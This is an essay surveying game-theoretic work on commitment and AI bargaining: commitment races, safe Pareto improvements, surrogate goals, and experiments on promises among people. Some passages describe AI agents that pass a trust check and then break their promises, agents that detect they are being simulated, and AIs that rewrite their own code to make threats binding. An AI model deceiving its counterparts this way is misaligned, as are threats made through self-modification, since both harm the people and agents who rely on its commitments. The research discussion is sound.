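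If simulation becomes cheaper, Alice still checks five times in six, but Bobble cheats less often. Bobble cheats 1% of the time for every $1,000 that the check costs. If the check costs more than $20,000, the arrangement is no longer worthwhile for Alice. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that when distrust of the player who can be simulated is the only obstacle to cooperation, sufficiently cheap simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation.

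In other games, simulation does harm. Suppose two people could start a successful business, after which one of them will protect her share with a four-letter password. Her partner would not dare to guess it, because a wrong guess means prison. But if he can simulate her with little effort, he can learn the password and take the money. She foresees this and refuses to start the business, so both miss out on the profit. In Chicken, a driver who is certain to simulate the other gives up the first move, because the other can commit to driving straight and the simulating driver will foresee this and swerve. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can only help the player who uses it.

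These results assume that the simulation is perfect, predicting even the other player's random choices, and that the simulated agent cannot tell it is in a simulation. Kovařík and colleagues expect the second assumption to become harder to ensure as AI agents grow more capable.

### What would settle the question

A convincing demonstration would need agents from different developers, real money and people trying to cheat. Each agent would disclose whatever the scheme requires, and the other side would decide whether to rely on its commitment. A separate team would earn a reward for every agent it built that passed the check and then broke its promise. The organisers would measure how often honest agents pass, p, and how often cheats pass, q. Testing only cheats that nobody had designed to pass would show little, because the check might still be easy to fool.

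The check must be better when the stakes are higher. Alice gains $25,000 from each honest assistant she hires and loses $100,000 to each cheat. If half the assistants on offer are cheats and she hires only those that pass, p must be more than four times q for her to profit on average. If a cheat could cost her $1 million, p would have to be more than 40 times q. The team should also earn the reward for agents that keep to the exact terms of the promise but defeat its purpose, because a scheme could pass every test of its mechanism and still fail as Terra did.

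## Does the power to commit lead to races and deadlock?

Better ways of checking commitments would make threats, as well as promises, more credible. Agents who can bind themselves easily may end up fighting, because each may hurry to commit before the other. Scholars of war usually worry about too little commitment instead. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, names commitment problems as one of the main reasons states fight when both would be better off settling.

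### Committing before learning

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, and it threatens anyone it expects to give in. Kokotajlo calls these agents both cowards and bullies. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other, so they end up in a commitment race, where each wants to commit before it learns what the other has done.

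Committing "first" here means committing without being influenced by the other agent's commitment, so an agent that commits on Tuesday, unaware that the other committed on Monday, still counts as going first. Agents can also learn by thinking. One that works out that its opponent will probably dare already has a reason to swerve, so it may prefer to commit before thinking about the opponent. Both agents would be better off if both learned more before committing, but each gains by going early. Sensible agents may therefore make foolish commitments. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, though she had no way to bind herself to do it.

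### Two ideas of a fair share

Agents that only want to protect themselves from bullies can have the same problem. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think about game theory and then alter themselves to punish anyone who demands too much. One defines a fair share by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

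Suppose two AIs have 100 units to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. The second AI has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, because no other division gives a higher product of their gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI 66⅔ and the second 33⅓, because the most the first could gain is 100, twice the second's maximum of 50. If the first AI follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and the second follows Nash, they demand 116⅔ units in total, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

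An agent could avoid some of these fights by accepting more than one norm. In 2021, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, tested learning agents that could switch norms depending on the circumstances. These agents cooperated significantly more, but some bargaining failures remained. Refusing to adapt will sometimes prevent a deal, but an agent that adapts to every norm is easy to exploit.

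### A race in Chicken

The payoffs from Chicken show how a race to commit could raise the risk of disaster. Suppose each driver can commit to dare without knowing whether the other has done so. A driver who waits will see whether the other has committed and, if so, will swerve. If both wait, they play the random equilibrium, which is worth 8/3 to each.

| | Second driver commits blindly | Second driver waits |
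|---|---|---|
| **First driver commits blindly** | -9, -9 | 5, 1 |
| **First driver waits** | 1, 5 | 8/3, 8/3 |

This is another game of Chicken, played one step earlier. Let c be the probability that the other driver commits. Committing is then worth

-9c + 5(1 - c) = 5 - 14c

and waiting is worth

c + (8/3)(1 - c) = 8/3 - 5c/3

Blind commitment therefore pays if c is below 7/37, or about 19%.

If each driver commits with exactly this probability, neither can gain by changing. Both commit 3.6% of the time and crash. In another 1.8% of games neither commits, but both happen to dare in the random equilibrium. The total risk of a crash is 2/37, or 5.4%, almost double the 2.8% risk without commitment. Each driver expects about 2.35 instead of 2.67, so the power to commit has made both worse off. (There are also two safe equilibria, in which one driver always commits and the other always waits.)

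Mistaken beliefs are much more dangerous. If each driver thinks the other has a 10% chance of committing, committing seems worth 3.6 and waiting only 2.5, so both commit and crash. Higher stakes make drivers with accurate beliefs more careful. If each lost 99 in a crash instead of 9, blind commitment would be worthwhile only if c were below about 2%.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of how AI agents would behave. It assumes that a driver who waits always gives in, which some of Kokotajlo's critics deny.

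### Impasse and delay in bargaining theory

Economists studied similar problems much earlier. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) describes a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford in which two bargainers announce their demands simultaneously. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns how much backing down would cost and then decides whether to back down. According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), Crawford showed that if high costs are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some risk of disagreement. A bargainer who expects the other to be able to back down has less to fear from demanding a lot. Similarly, drivers in the race in Chicken are tempted to commit because they think the other probably hasn't.

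The risk disappears in some models where both sides know the costs of backing down. Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, found a single equilibrium, in which a bargainer's share rises with their own marginal cost of backing down. The outcome is efficient, so commitment affects how the total is divided but does not cause an impasse. In Dutta's related model, if backing down costs each side as much as it concedes, each side's share can be anywhere from a third to two-thirds of the total. If only one side's cost triples, that side's share is between 60% and 80%.

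Dutta's model also gives bargainers a reason not to demand too much. Suppose again that a side that backs down suffers a penalty equal to the share it concedes, and that the first bargainer demands 90%. The second can demand 50%. It will not back down, because accepting 10% would mean conceding 40%, and the penalty would exceed what it received. The first bargainer can still accept 50%, lose 40% to the penalty and keep 10%, which is better than nothing. The excessive demand has therefore strengthened the other side's commitment.

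Uncertainty about whether a commitment will hold brings back the risk of impasse. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* summarises a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen in which attempts at incompatible commitments may be unavoidable if they are not certain to succeed. Each attempt slightly reduces the bargainer's payoff and works with probability q. A bargainer who tries gets nearly everything if their attempt works and the other's fails, so both try. Both attempts succeed with probability q², leaving neither side able to give way. If attempts work 90% of the time, bargaining breaks down 81% of the time. If they always worked, one bargainer could avoid the loss from trying by letting the other take everything, although an outcome with a high risk of conflict would still be possible.

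An impasse can be temporary. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) let commitments decay at random times. The two sides begin with incompatible demands and waste time waiting for one commitment to decay, but faster decay leads to more equal terms. With more than two parties, the outcome also depends on the voting rule. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that an inefficient equilibrium always exists if everyone must agree, whereas every equilibrium is efficient under majority rule, where a majority can leave out somebody who demands too much.

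These models suggest that commitment causes deadlock mainly when agents bind themselves without knowing whether the other side is or will be bound. This is a narrower claim than Kokotajlo's.

### Why people seldom fight this way

People can make threats too, but they rarely end up in ruinous fights over them. One reason is reputation. A child who hands over lunch money today may face more bullies tomorrow, so even a child who cares only about consequences may refuse.

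An experiment in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) suggests that a shared idea of fairness also helps. Pairs of people divided 12 euros, and in one version both could first commit to a minimum share. Most committed to about half, and in the late rounds pairs lost almost none of the money. Without commitment, pairs kept losing money through rejected offers. But an equal split of 12 euros is an obvious compromise, and Kokotajlo's two AIs had no obvious compromise available.

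Kokotajlo thinks AI systems may have less protection than people. An AI might bind itself permanently by altering its code and might find it easier to prove that it had done so. Some AIs may be too powerful for their victims to retaliate against. Reputation may matter little if a single threat is devastating or if an agent expects to meet few others. People make brutal threats where no authority restrains them, so AI systems would need to do better than people have.

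### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that only agents who reward commitments get into commitment races. Suppose two players must divide 10 units or get nothing, and one of them insists on keeping 6. Yudkowsky, who considers 5 fair, would accept with a probability just under 5/6. The demand would then yield slightly less than 5 on average, which is worse than proposing an even split. He would accept a demand for 9 with a probability just under 5/9. Committing earlier doesn't help the other player, because these probabilities don't depend on when the demand was made.

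The same policy works in Chicken. If 3 is a fair payoff, a driver who sees that the other has committed should dare slightly more than one time in seven, which makes committing worth just under 3. But against a driver who has already committed, this policy yields about -0.43 on average, while always swerving yields 1, so the policy is worthwhile only if it prevents enough commitments.

The policy can't deter an agent that committed before considering it. It also doesn't reconcile two ideas of fairness, though it reduces the losses from the disagreement. In the division of 100 units, the AI that believes in an equal split would accept the other's demand for 66⅔ with a probability just under 3/4, so they would fail to reach a deal about a quarter of the time instead of always.

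Yudkowsky acknowledged that he did not know how to derive such a policy from first principles. Even if a solution exists, an AI would have to find it in time. Kokotajlo worries that the pressure to commit early would lead AIs to commit before they were wise enough.

### Is there really any hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), disputes this pressure. It argues that an agent can think about its own commitment for as long as it likes if it does not look at the other agent's commitment first. The agent only has to commit before it reads or simulates the other agent, and before it has used so much computing power that others can no longer simulate it.

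The essay also proposes punishments proportional to the disagreement. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Both end up with 47%, a small loss. A larger overlap does much more damage. If each had committed to 60% under the same rule, both would end up with 20%.

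Days after publishing the essay, its author described a "potentially fatal flaw" in it. An agent could make an exception and give in to opponents that committed before they knew about the exception. This would avoid a fight and could not have encouraged them to commit. But an ignorant and inflexible opponent would then win after all, and the race might return. The author still thought proportionate punishments might keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

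The Boomerang protocol would instead build a delay into the system that records commitments. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, and the agent that made it can withdraw it until then. Before the period ends, the agent submits a final decision in an encoded form that others cannot yet read but can verify later. An agent may make its final decision depend on another agent's only if its own period ends later.

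Suppose Alice commits to dare at one second past noon, and Bob does the same a second later, before he hears of her commitment. Bob can then submit the decision "withdraw if Alice does not". If Alice keeps her commitment, the system cancels Bob's and he swerves. This prevents a crash, but Alice still gains from committing a second earlier. A further rule lets the two replace a hasty arrangement with one that both prefer.

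The protocol lets anyone who learns Alice's decision cancel the commitment, to stop her from proving early that she will not withdraw. She might get around this by using a trusted go-between. A larger problem is that she could make a binding commitment elsewhere, so the protocol needs a system that nearly everyone uses.

### Updateless agents also have to stop thinking

Some people expect advanced AIs to avoid commitment races by following updateless decision theory. Such an agent keeps to the policy that looked best beforehand, so learning of a threat later need not change what it does. But it still has to choose a policy at some point. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and points out that no real agent can work out all the consequences in advance.

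An agent that stops thinking early may fix a policy based on poor guesses about others, but thinking for longer may lead it to discover facts about them that would weaken its position. Two updateless drivers who each start out believing that the other will probably swerve may both choose never to swerve.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it can respond to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. This is true of an agent that has already chosen a good policy, but the earlier self must still decide which facts should change its behaviour. Two agents with different starting beliefs may also choose policies that clash.

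### When looking first has a price

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how the Center on Long-Term Risk now models the problem. Before bargaining, each AI can bind itself to a program or to limits on the program it will use later. It can also prepare, for example by thinking longer, and open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. Bargaining begins once each knows the other's program. The programs can respond to each other, so the AIs need not choose between a rigid demand and surrender. The model assumes all commitments are credible and leaves out reputation. It does not assume the AIs will reach a Nash equilibrium.

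DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* explains why players can still make incompatible demands. Bill could avoid a clash by reading Rose's program before choosing his own. But Rose can foresee that a player who looks first probably intends to give in, which gives her a reason to write a program that demands more from such players. Suppose it demands 70 of 100 units from a player who looked and an unknown amount from one who did not. Bill can look and get 30, or demand 50 without looking. If a clash would leave him with nothing, demanding 50 is better whenever he thinks there is more than a 60% chance that it is compatible with Rose's demand.

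Bill might instead submit a program that lowers its demand if the two demands clash, but this gives Rose a reason to demand more from such programs. The two also cannot count on reasoning alike, because even if they follow the same decision theory, they may have different evidence or notice different things about each other.

DiGiovanni does not conclude that conflict is inevitable, and says the argument requires only that an agent is willing to risk a clash and expects worse terms if it looks first. The center's main proposal is to make clashes less harmful through safe Pareto improvements, which do not require the agents to agree on what is fair.

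### How to test for a race

The answer depends partly on how often agents commit before they know what others have done, and how often those who wait give in. Researchers could measure both by having AI agents from different developers bargain over something valuable, with and without the power to bind themselves. The developers should not have prepared the agents to cooperate with one another. The researchers would vary how long it takes each side to see the other's commitment. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two AIs each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done.

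If commitment leads to races, agreements should fail more often when agents can bind themselves, especially when the delay is long, and more capable agents should do no better. If Yudkowsky is right, more capable agents should learn to make unfair demands unprofitable, and their opponents should stop making such demands. Researchers would also need to test agents with different standards of fairness, because copies of one model might agree only because they had the same training.

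The center plans simpler tests of whether current models recommend irreversible commitments too readily, or fail to seek relevant information first when they have the time and tools to do so. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases and is unsure how well the results will apply to future systems. Good results in low-stakes, repeated games would be weak evidence of how an agent would behave in a single encounter with enormous stakes, where it might have little reputation to protect and no second chance to learn.

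## Agreements that help both sides whatever would have happened otherwise

Two drivers in Chicken may fail to reach an agreement even if they can talk for as long as they like and sign one that is certain to hold. The value of an agreement depends on what would happen without it, called the default outcome, and the drivers may disagree about what that is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, both players expect mutual defection by default, so both gain by binding themselves to cooperate.

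Tossing a coin to decide who dares would give each driver 3 on average and prevent a crash. But suppose each driver thinks that, without the coin, they would have an 80% chance of winning, a 10% chance of giving way and a 10% chance of crashing. The default then seems to be worth

0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × (-9) = 3.2

so both refuse the coin. They cannot both be right, since they cannot both win four times in five, but no agreement can give each of them 3.2 when the most they can share is 6.

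Asking the drivers to say honestly what they expect would not help much, since each has a reason to say they expect to win. The folk theorems for programs show that an even split can be an equilibrium, but they don't show how drivers who dispute the default would come to choose that split.

### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) looks for agreements that players can accept without settling this dispute. A safe Pareto improvement is an agreed change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off as in the original game, however they would have played it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the idea grew out of "surrogate goals", which Oesterheld proposed in 2016. An agent adopts a surrogate goal, something it did not care about before, in the hope that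 others will threaten that instead of what it originally valued.

In the paper's main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each appoints a commission to decide what to do. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and can raise an army or not. Raising an army is better whatever the other side does, so by default both raise one and face these payoffs:

| | Second country demands | Second country refrains |
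|---|---|---|
| **First country demands** | -3, -3 | 2, 0 |
| **First country refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Without armies, conflicting demands would give each country 1 instead of causing a war, and the other payoffs would stay the same. The countries therefore agree to forbid armies, and tell their commissions to treat conflicting demands as though they still gave each country -3. The commissions face the same choice as before and should make the same demands. If those demands conflict, each country gets 1 instead of -3.

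The odd instruction is essential. If the countries only banned armies, demanding the desert would carry no risk, so both commissions would demand it and each country would get 1. A country that had expected to get 2 would refuse to sign.

The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that players never choose a dominated action, and that removing such an action does not change how they play the rest of the game. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure, or are isomorphic, if one can match up their actions so that each player's payoffs in one game are a positive multiple of their payoffs in the other, plus a constant.

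Each country also needs to know that the other has given the same instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that programs that read each other can provide this assurance, as long as the default gives each player at least their threat point.

### A clash that costs 2 instead of 9

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies the idea to a version of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede.

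| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves | Second driver concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First driver dares** | -9, -9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **First driver swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The second driver gets 0 by conceding and 1 or 3 by swerving, so without an agreement he never concedes, and the two play ordinary Chicken. But conceding would give them a combined payoff of 8, while ordinary Chicken never gives them more than 6. They can share the difference if they bind themselves in advance.

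They do this by playing a token game. Each privately writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. The words matter only because the drivers have committed to act on them as follows.

| First driver writes | Second driver writes | What they then do | Payoffs | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | Dare | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | -2, -2 | -9, -9 |
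| Dare | Swerve | Second concedes, first pays him 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Swerve | Dare | Second concedes, first pays him 5 | 3, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Swerve | Swerve | Second concedes, first pays him 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |

In the top row, if the drivers crash with probability x, each driver's expected payoff is -9x + 3(1 - x) = 3 - 12x, which is -2 when x is 5/12. This -2 is an average, so the drivers still risk a crash, which would give each of them -9.

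The agreement changes every payoff v in ordinary Chicken to 0.5v + 2.5. A payoff of 5 stays at 5, and every lower payoff rises. A driver who is sure of winning therefore loses nothing by signing, and in all four cases at least one driver gains. Neither driver has to say, or even know, what they expected to happen.

Reducing only the harm from a crash could leave both drivers worse off, although it would be a simpler change. Suppose each driver lost 2 in a crash instead of 9. If the other driver dares with probability p, daring yields 5 - 7p and swerving still yields 3 - 2p, so in the random equilibrium each driver dares 40% of the time instead of one time in six. Each would expect 2.2, down from 2.67. The token game avoids this because it also reduces the harm from giving way. It halves both what a driver gains by daring against a swerver and what they lose by daring against a darer. The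 drivers still write "dare" one time in six, and each expects 3.83.

### Finding something to share

In ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, a token game cannot help the drivers, even if they can pay each other. Three of the four outcomes already have the highest possible total payoff, so one driver can gain in them only if the other loses. The payoffs of 1, 3 and 5 must therefore stay the same. If a formula that multiplies each payoff by one number and adds another leaves those three unchanged, it also leaves -9 unchanged.

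A small asymmetry is enough to make some improvement possible. Suppose the first driver gets 6 for winning instead of 5. Her winning, with a total payoff of 7 for the two drivers, is now the only outcome that cannot be improved on. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a token game with payments that changes each of the first driver's payoffs from v to 0.8v + 1.2, so she gets −6 instead of −9 from a clash, while the second driver's payoffs stay the same. More generally, an improvement with payments exists if no outcome that could occur by default has the highest total payoff in the game. If some default outcomes do have the highest total, an improvement requires a player who gets the same payoff in all of those highest-total outcomes, and that payoff must be the best or worst of several the player could get by default.

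Players can sometimes also gain by committing to destroy, or "burn", value. In one of the paper's games, an improvement has to raise the first player's payoff from 4 to 5 in one outcome while leaving the second player at 0, because a higher payoff for the second player would change the structure of the game. The players can reach an outcome worth 5 to each, so they commit to that outcome and to having the second player destroy his 5. In two-player games where an improvement is impossible without burning, only one of the players can benefit from it.

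The players could sell the value they would otherwise destroy. In ordinary Chicken, the drivers create a contract that pays its holder 24 if both write "dare" and nothing otherwise. If both write "dare", they actually swerve, get 3 each and pay the holder 12 each, which leaves each driver with -9, the same as in a crash. A buyer who expects the random equilibrium thinks there is a 1 in 36 chance that both will write "dare", and so would pay up to 2/3 for the contract. The drivers split the price and keep it whatever they write. At that price, their expected total rises from 16/3 to 6, the most the game allows.

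This is insurance in reverse, since the drivers receive a fixed sum and pay out when things go badly. The buyer has to estimate the odds, as in any bet, but the drivers do not. The drivers must make no other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by committing to behave badly. The buyer must have no influence over their choices, and the price must stay hidden until they have chosen. Under these conditions, the method fails only if all the possible default outcomes have the same total and no other outcome has a higher one. It also assumes that the drivers can afford to pay, which is as much of a problem here as with fines and damages.

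To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with three to nine actions per player and random payoffs between 0 and 1.

| Method | Games with a safe Pareto improvement | Games where only one player can gain |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions to delegates | 6.4% | 0% |
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | 0% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 2.6% |
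| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% |

Payments make by far the largest difference, more than tripling the average gain from token games. But in 71% of the games that payments can improve, only one player can benefit, so the other has no positive reason to sign. Random payoffs are a poor sample of real disputes, so the percentages are more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how many conflicts those methods would ease.

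### Promises that others can check afterwards

The countries in the desert example need to verify the goals each commission has been given. This is difficult if the commissioners are people, because they may privately keep their old aims. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies promises that others can verify ex post, by watching what the players do. Token games meet this standard because everyone can see what the drivers wrote, the result of a public lottery and what the drivers then did. The drivers also don't need delegates.

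The paper's example is a seaway that melting ice has opened between two countries. By default, each claims only the disputed part, either by sending its navy or by making an announcement. A country that sends its navy against an announcement gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two announcements give 2 each, and two navies give -10 each. Claiming the whole seaway is a dominated action, but if both countries did so and only one sent its navy, they would get 8 and -1, a total of 7. The token game uses this outcome as a lottery prize. Its winner has a two-thirds chance of getting the 8 and otherwise gets the -1, which comes to 5 on average, while the loser gets an average of 2 instead of 0. No money changes hands. Each payoff v is meant to become 0.6v + 2. (By this formula a clash would yield -4 for each country, although the paper's table has -5.5.)

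Players can also promise not to use certain actions, which the paper calls disarmament. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players can give up defection. Such improvements are hard to find in larger games, because removing an action can change which of the remaining actions are dominated. Deciding whether a game has such an improvement is NP-complete, whereas a computer can quickly determine whether a token game with lotteries would help.

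If players can prove what they would have done by default, they can make an even more powerful commitment, which is to replace only the bad outcomes, for instance by both swerving whenever they would have crashed. This works in any game where some possible default outcome leaves room for improvement. But the default has to be settled independently of the agreement, since a driver who knew that every crash would be replaced by a payoff of 3 would always choose to dare. As an example of an independent default, the paper suggests a player who is known to be planning to follow the advice of a forthcoming publication.

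### Programs that renegotiate

A player with firm beliefs about the other side might still turn down an improvement for fear that being willing to compromise would invite tougher demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines this problem for players who submit programs that read each other's code.

In one example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their clients. The first slot is worth 3 to one client and 1 to the other, the second slot is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the clients don't meet and get nothing. Each client may think the other's assistant will probably give way, and so submit a program that insists on their own favourite slot.

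A renegotiation program first works out what the two original programs would do. If the result is wasteful, it announces a set of better outcomes that it would accept. This set can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, they act as the original programs would have. The two assistants can therefore keep demanding their favourite slots and still fall back on the third slot.

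DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player does at least as well by using programs that together guarantee both players a minimum payoff. A player's minimum is the lowest payoff they get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. In Chicken this is 1, the payoff for giving way. Two drivers who would have crashed and got -9 each are instead sure of at least 1 each. Offering this fallback is safe because it gives the other driver no more than they would get by giving way, so it does not reward them for causing a clash.

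The result guarantees only this minimum, and the paper shows that players may get no more. In Chicken, they could end up with a total of 2 when 6 was available. If two players are dividing 10 units and get nothing when they disagree, the lowest efficient payoff is 0, so the guarantee is worthless. The guarantee is most valuable when fighting is much worse than surrender.

The players must also be able to read each other's programs exactly, know each other's payoffs and submit their programs independently. Each must believe that offering to renegotiate will not make the other bargain harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three researchers worked, says in its 2026 research agenda that one of the paper's algorithms needs revising because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

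### Would players bargain harder?

Players who expect a clash to do less harm may demand more, just as insured people may take less care. The seriousness of this problem depends on the kind of improvement. In the desert example, a clash is as bad for the commissions as before, but no worse for the countries than a peaceful compromise. A country that foresees the agreement would therefore want to appoint a more aggressive commission. In the token version of Chicken, the drivers' real payoffs keep their old proportions, so a driver choosing a representative would want the same one as before.

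The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes that agents should join such an agreement only if the other side's demands would have been the same without their participation. An agent might pass this test by demanding 60% whether or not the other side joins. But if it would have demanded only 50% had it known from the start that the other side would not join, the prospect of an agreement has still made it more aggressive. The Center leaves open whether agents should also have to pass a stricter test that rules this out.

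Neither test deals with an opponent who refuses to join the agreement and demands more from anyone willing to join. Proponents reply that an agent can offer its fallback only to opponents who do not do this, so an opponent who bargains harder loses the benefit. This assumes that opponents respond to the details of an agent's policy. They might look only at whether the agent uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and treat that as a sign of weakness.

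### Why play two games alike?

Schelling's work on focal points gives a reason to doubt the assumption that players treat isomorphic games alike. It showed that people often coordinate using labels and context that are not in the payoffs. A driver may find it easier to write "dare" than to keep driving towards another car, even if the payoffs are the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that if context matters, it belongs in the description of the game, and the assumption then does not apply unless the players can carry the context over. This makes the assumption easier to defend, but it covers fewer games. The payoffs must also measure everything the players care about, including their attitude to risk. If the payoffs are only sums of money, halving the stakes could change how people play.

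The assumption about dominated actions can also fail. In the modified Chicken, the second driver might concede if the two were going to meet again, or if the first driver could make a commitment of her own.

Oesterheld raises a more basic difficulty, which is that an agreement can be better than the default even if the default is the wrong comparison. In a game of chicken, a driver who could throw out the steering wheel might do better than under either the agreement or the default. One response is to look for improvements on every strategy the players might have used, as DiGiovanni and colleagues do, but this requires assumptions about what the players believe.

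### Who chooses the improvement?

A game may have many safe Pareto improvements, and the players may disagree about which one to use. In the Chicken game with the option to concede, the drivers could add 1 to every payoff instead of using 0.5v + 2.5. Each driver would then get -8 in a clash, and a winner would get 6. A driver who expects to win would prefer this version, while one who fears a clash would prefer 0.5v + 2.5. They could also add 2 to the first driver's payoffs and nothing to the second's, or the reverse. If each insists on a different version, they are back to playing Chicken.

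In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games, combining token games with payments created the most improvements, but also the most conflict over which improvement to choose. With this method, both players could gain but wanted different improvements in 8.4% of all games. In those games, a player who accepted the other's favourite got on average only 9% of their maximum gain, while the Nash bargaining solution, a standard compromise, gave each player about 62%. When the players could only give new instructions to delegates, without payments, such conflicts arose in 0.2% of games, and accepting the other's favourite still gave a player 46% of their maximum gain.

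These figures assume that both players know what each improvement is worth to the other. In practice, that value depends on what each player expects to happen by default, and players have the same reasons as before to misstate their expectations. The guarantee that DiGiovanni and colleagues prove avoids part of this problem, because players can secure the minimum without agreeing on a particular improvement. They still have to bargain over anything beyond that minimum.

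The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early decisions could prevent this. For instance, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, a sensible precaution against misalignment that would also stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left no humans to ask. The Center also asks whether agents would still have an incentive to join when one side commits first, and whether an agent can show that it has not raised its demands when others cannot check exactly what it would have done in other circumstances. A surrogate goal might show this, since others would only need to verify the change of goal, but it may work only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments.

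## What people and AI agents do when commitment is available

Most theories of commitment describe agents who know the payoffs and reason without mistakes. People and AI agents may overlook a useful commitment, misuse it, or cooperate without one. Researchers have tested this by having people and AI agents play games with and without ways to bind themselves.

### Promises about a shared resource

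In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested Hobbes's claim that promises are only words unless somebody can enforce them. They studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries and grazing land, where what one person takes is no longer available to others.

Suppose eight fishers share a lake, and each boat earns 36 minus the total number of boats. If every fisher sends 2 boats, each boat earns 20 and each fisher earns 40. But a fisher who sent 11 boats while the others kept to 2 would earn 121. In the Nash equilibrium, each fisher sends 4 boats and earns 16.

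The experiments compared three arrangements. In the first, people could talk once or repeatedly, but their agreements were not binding. In the second, they had repeated chances to punish each other. In the third, they talked once and then had repeated chances to punish. Ostrom and her colleagues concluded that groups can govern themselves without an outside enforcer. She reported in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, that isolated, anonymous participants took too much from the resource. Letting them talk reduced the overuse and raised their joint earnings, contrary to what game theory predicts.

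Talk seems to work better when people have less to gain by cheating. Mestelman (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, describes experiments in which participants could talk before every decision. Groups whose members could invest little effort in the resource soon earned nearly 100% of the maximum possible, while groups that could invest more earned about 60%. Similarly, owning only 4 boats limited what a fisher could earn by cheating to 72, instead of 121.

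The case for punishment is weaker. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports an experiment in which letting people punish each other did not increase cooperation or the yield from the resource, whether or not they could also talk. Informal agreements were significantly more effective.

Such agreements are not strictly commitments, because they leave every option open and carry no set penalty. People may have kept them because they tend to keep promises, or because they would face the same group again in the next round. The results count against Hobbes's view that words alone are too weak to restrain people, but they are weaker evidence about strangers who deal with each other only once.

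### Binding offers to pay for cooperation

James Andreoni and Hal Varian (1999) let people make binding offers before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player could offer to pay the other for cooperating. An offer of 4 to one player and 5 to the other was enough to make cooperation the dominant choice for both. Cooperation rose from 26% without offers to 50% with them.

Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, made the task harder by choosing games in which suitable offers made cooperation an equilibrium but not usually a dominant choice. They recruited 144 students, most of whom were graduate students or had high grades. Each student played 25 rounds, with partners changing at random. These were the payoffs, in cents, in the first of three games:

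| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 40, 52 | 8, 60 |
| **First player defects** | 52, 8 | 28, 24 |

Suppose the first player offers the second 12 for cooperating, and the second offers the first 16. These offers turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. Mutual cooperation now gives the players 44 and 48, while a player who defects alone gets 40 or 44, so neither gains by doing so. But if the first player expects the second to defect, it does better by defecting too, getting 28 instead of 24.

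| | Cooperation without offers | Cooperation with offers |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| Game 2 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| Game 3 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

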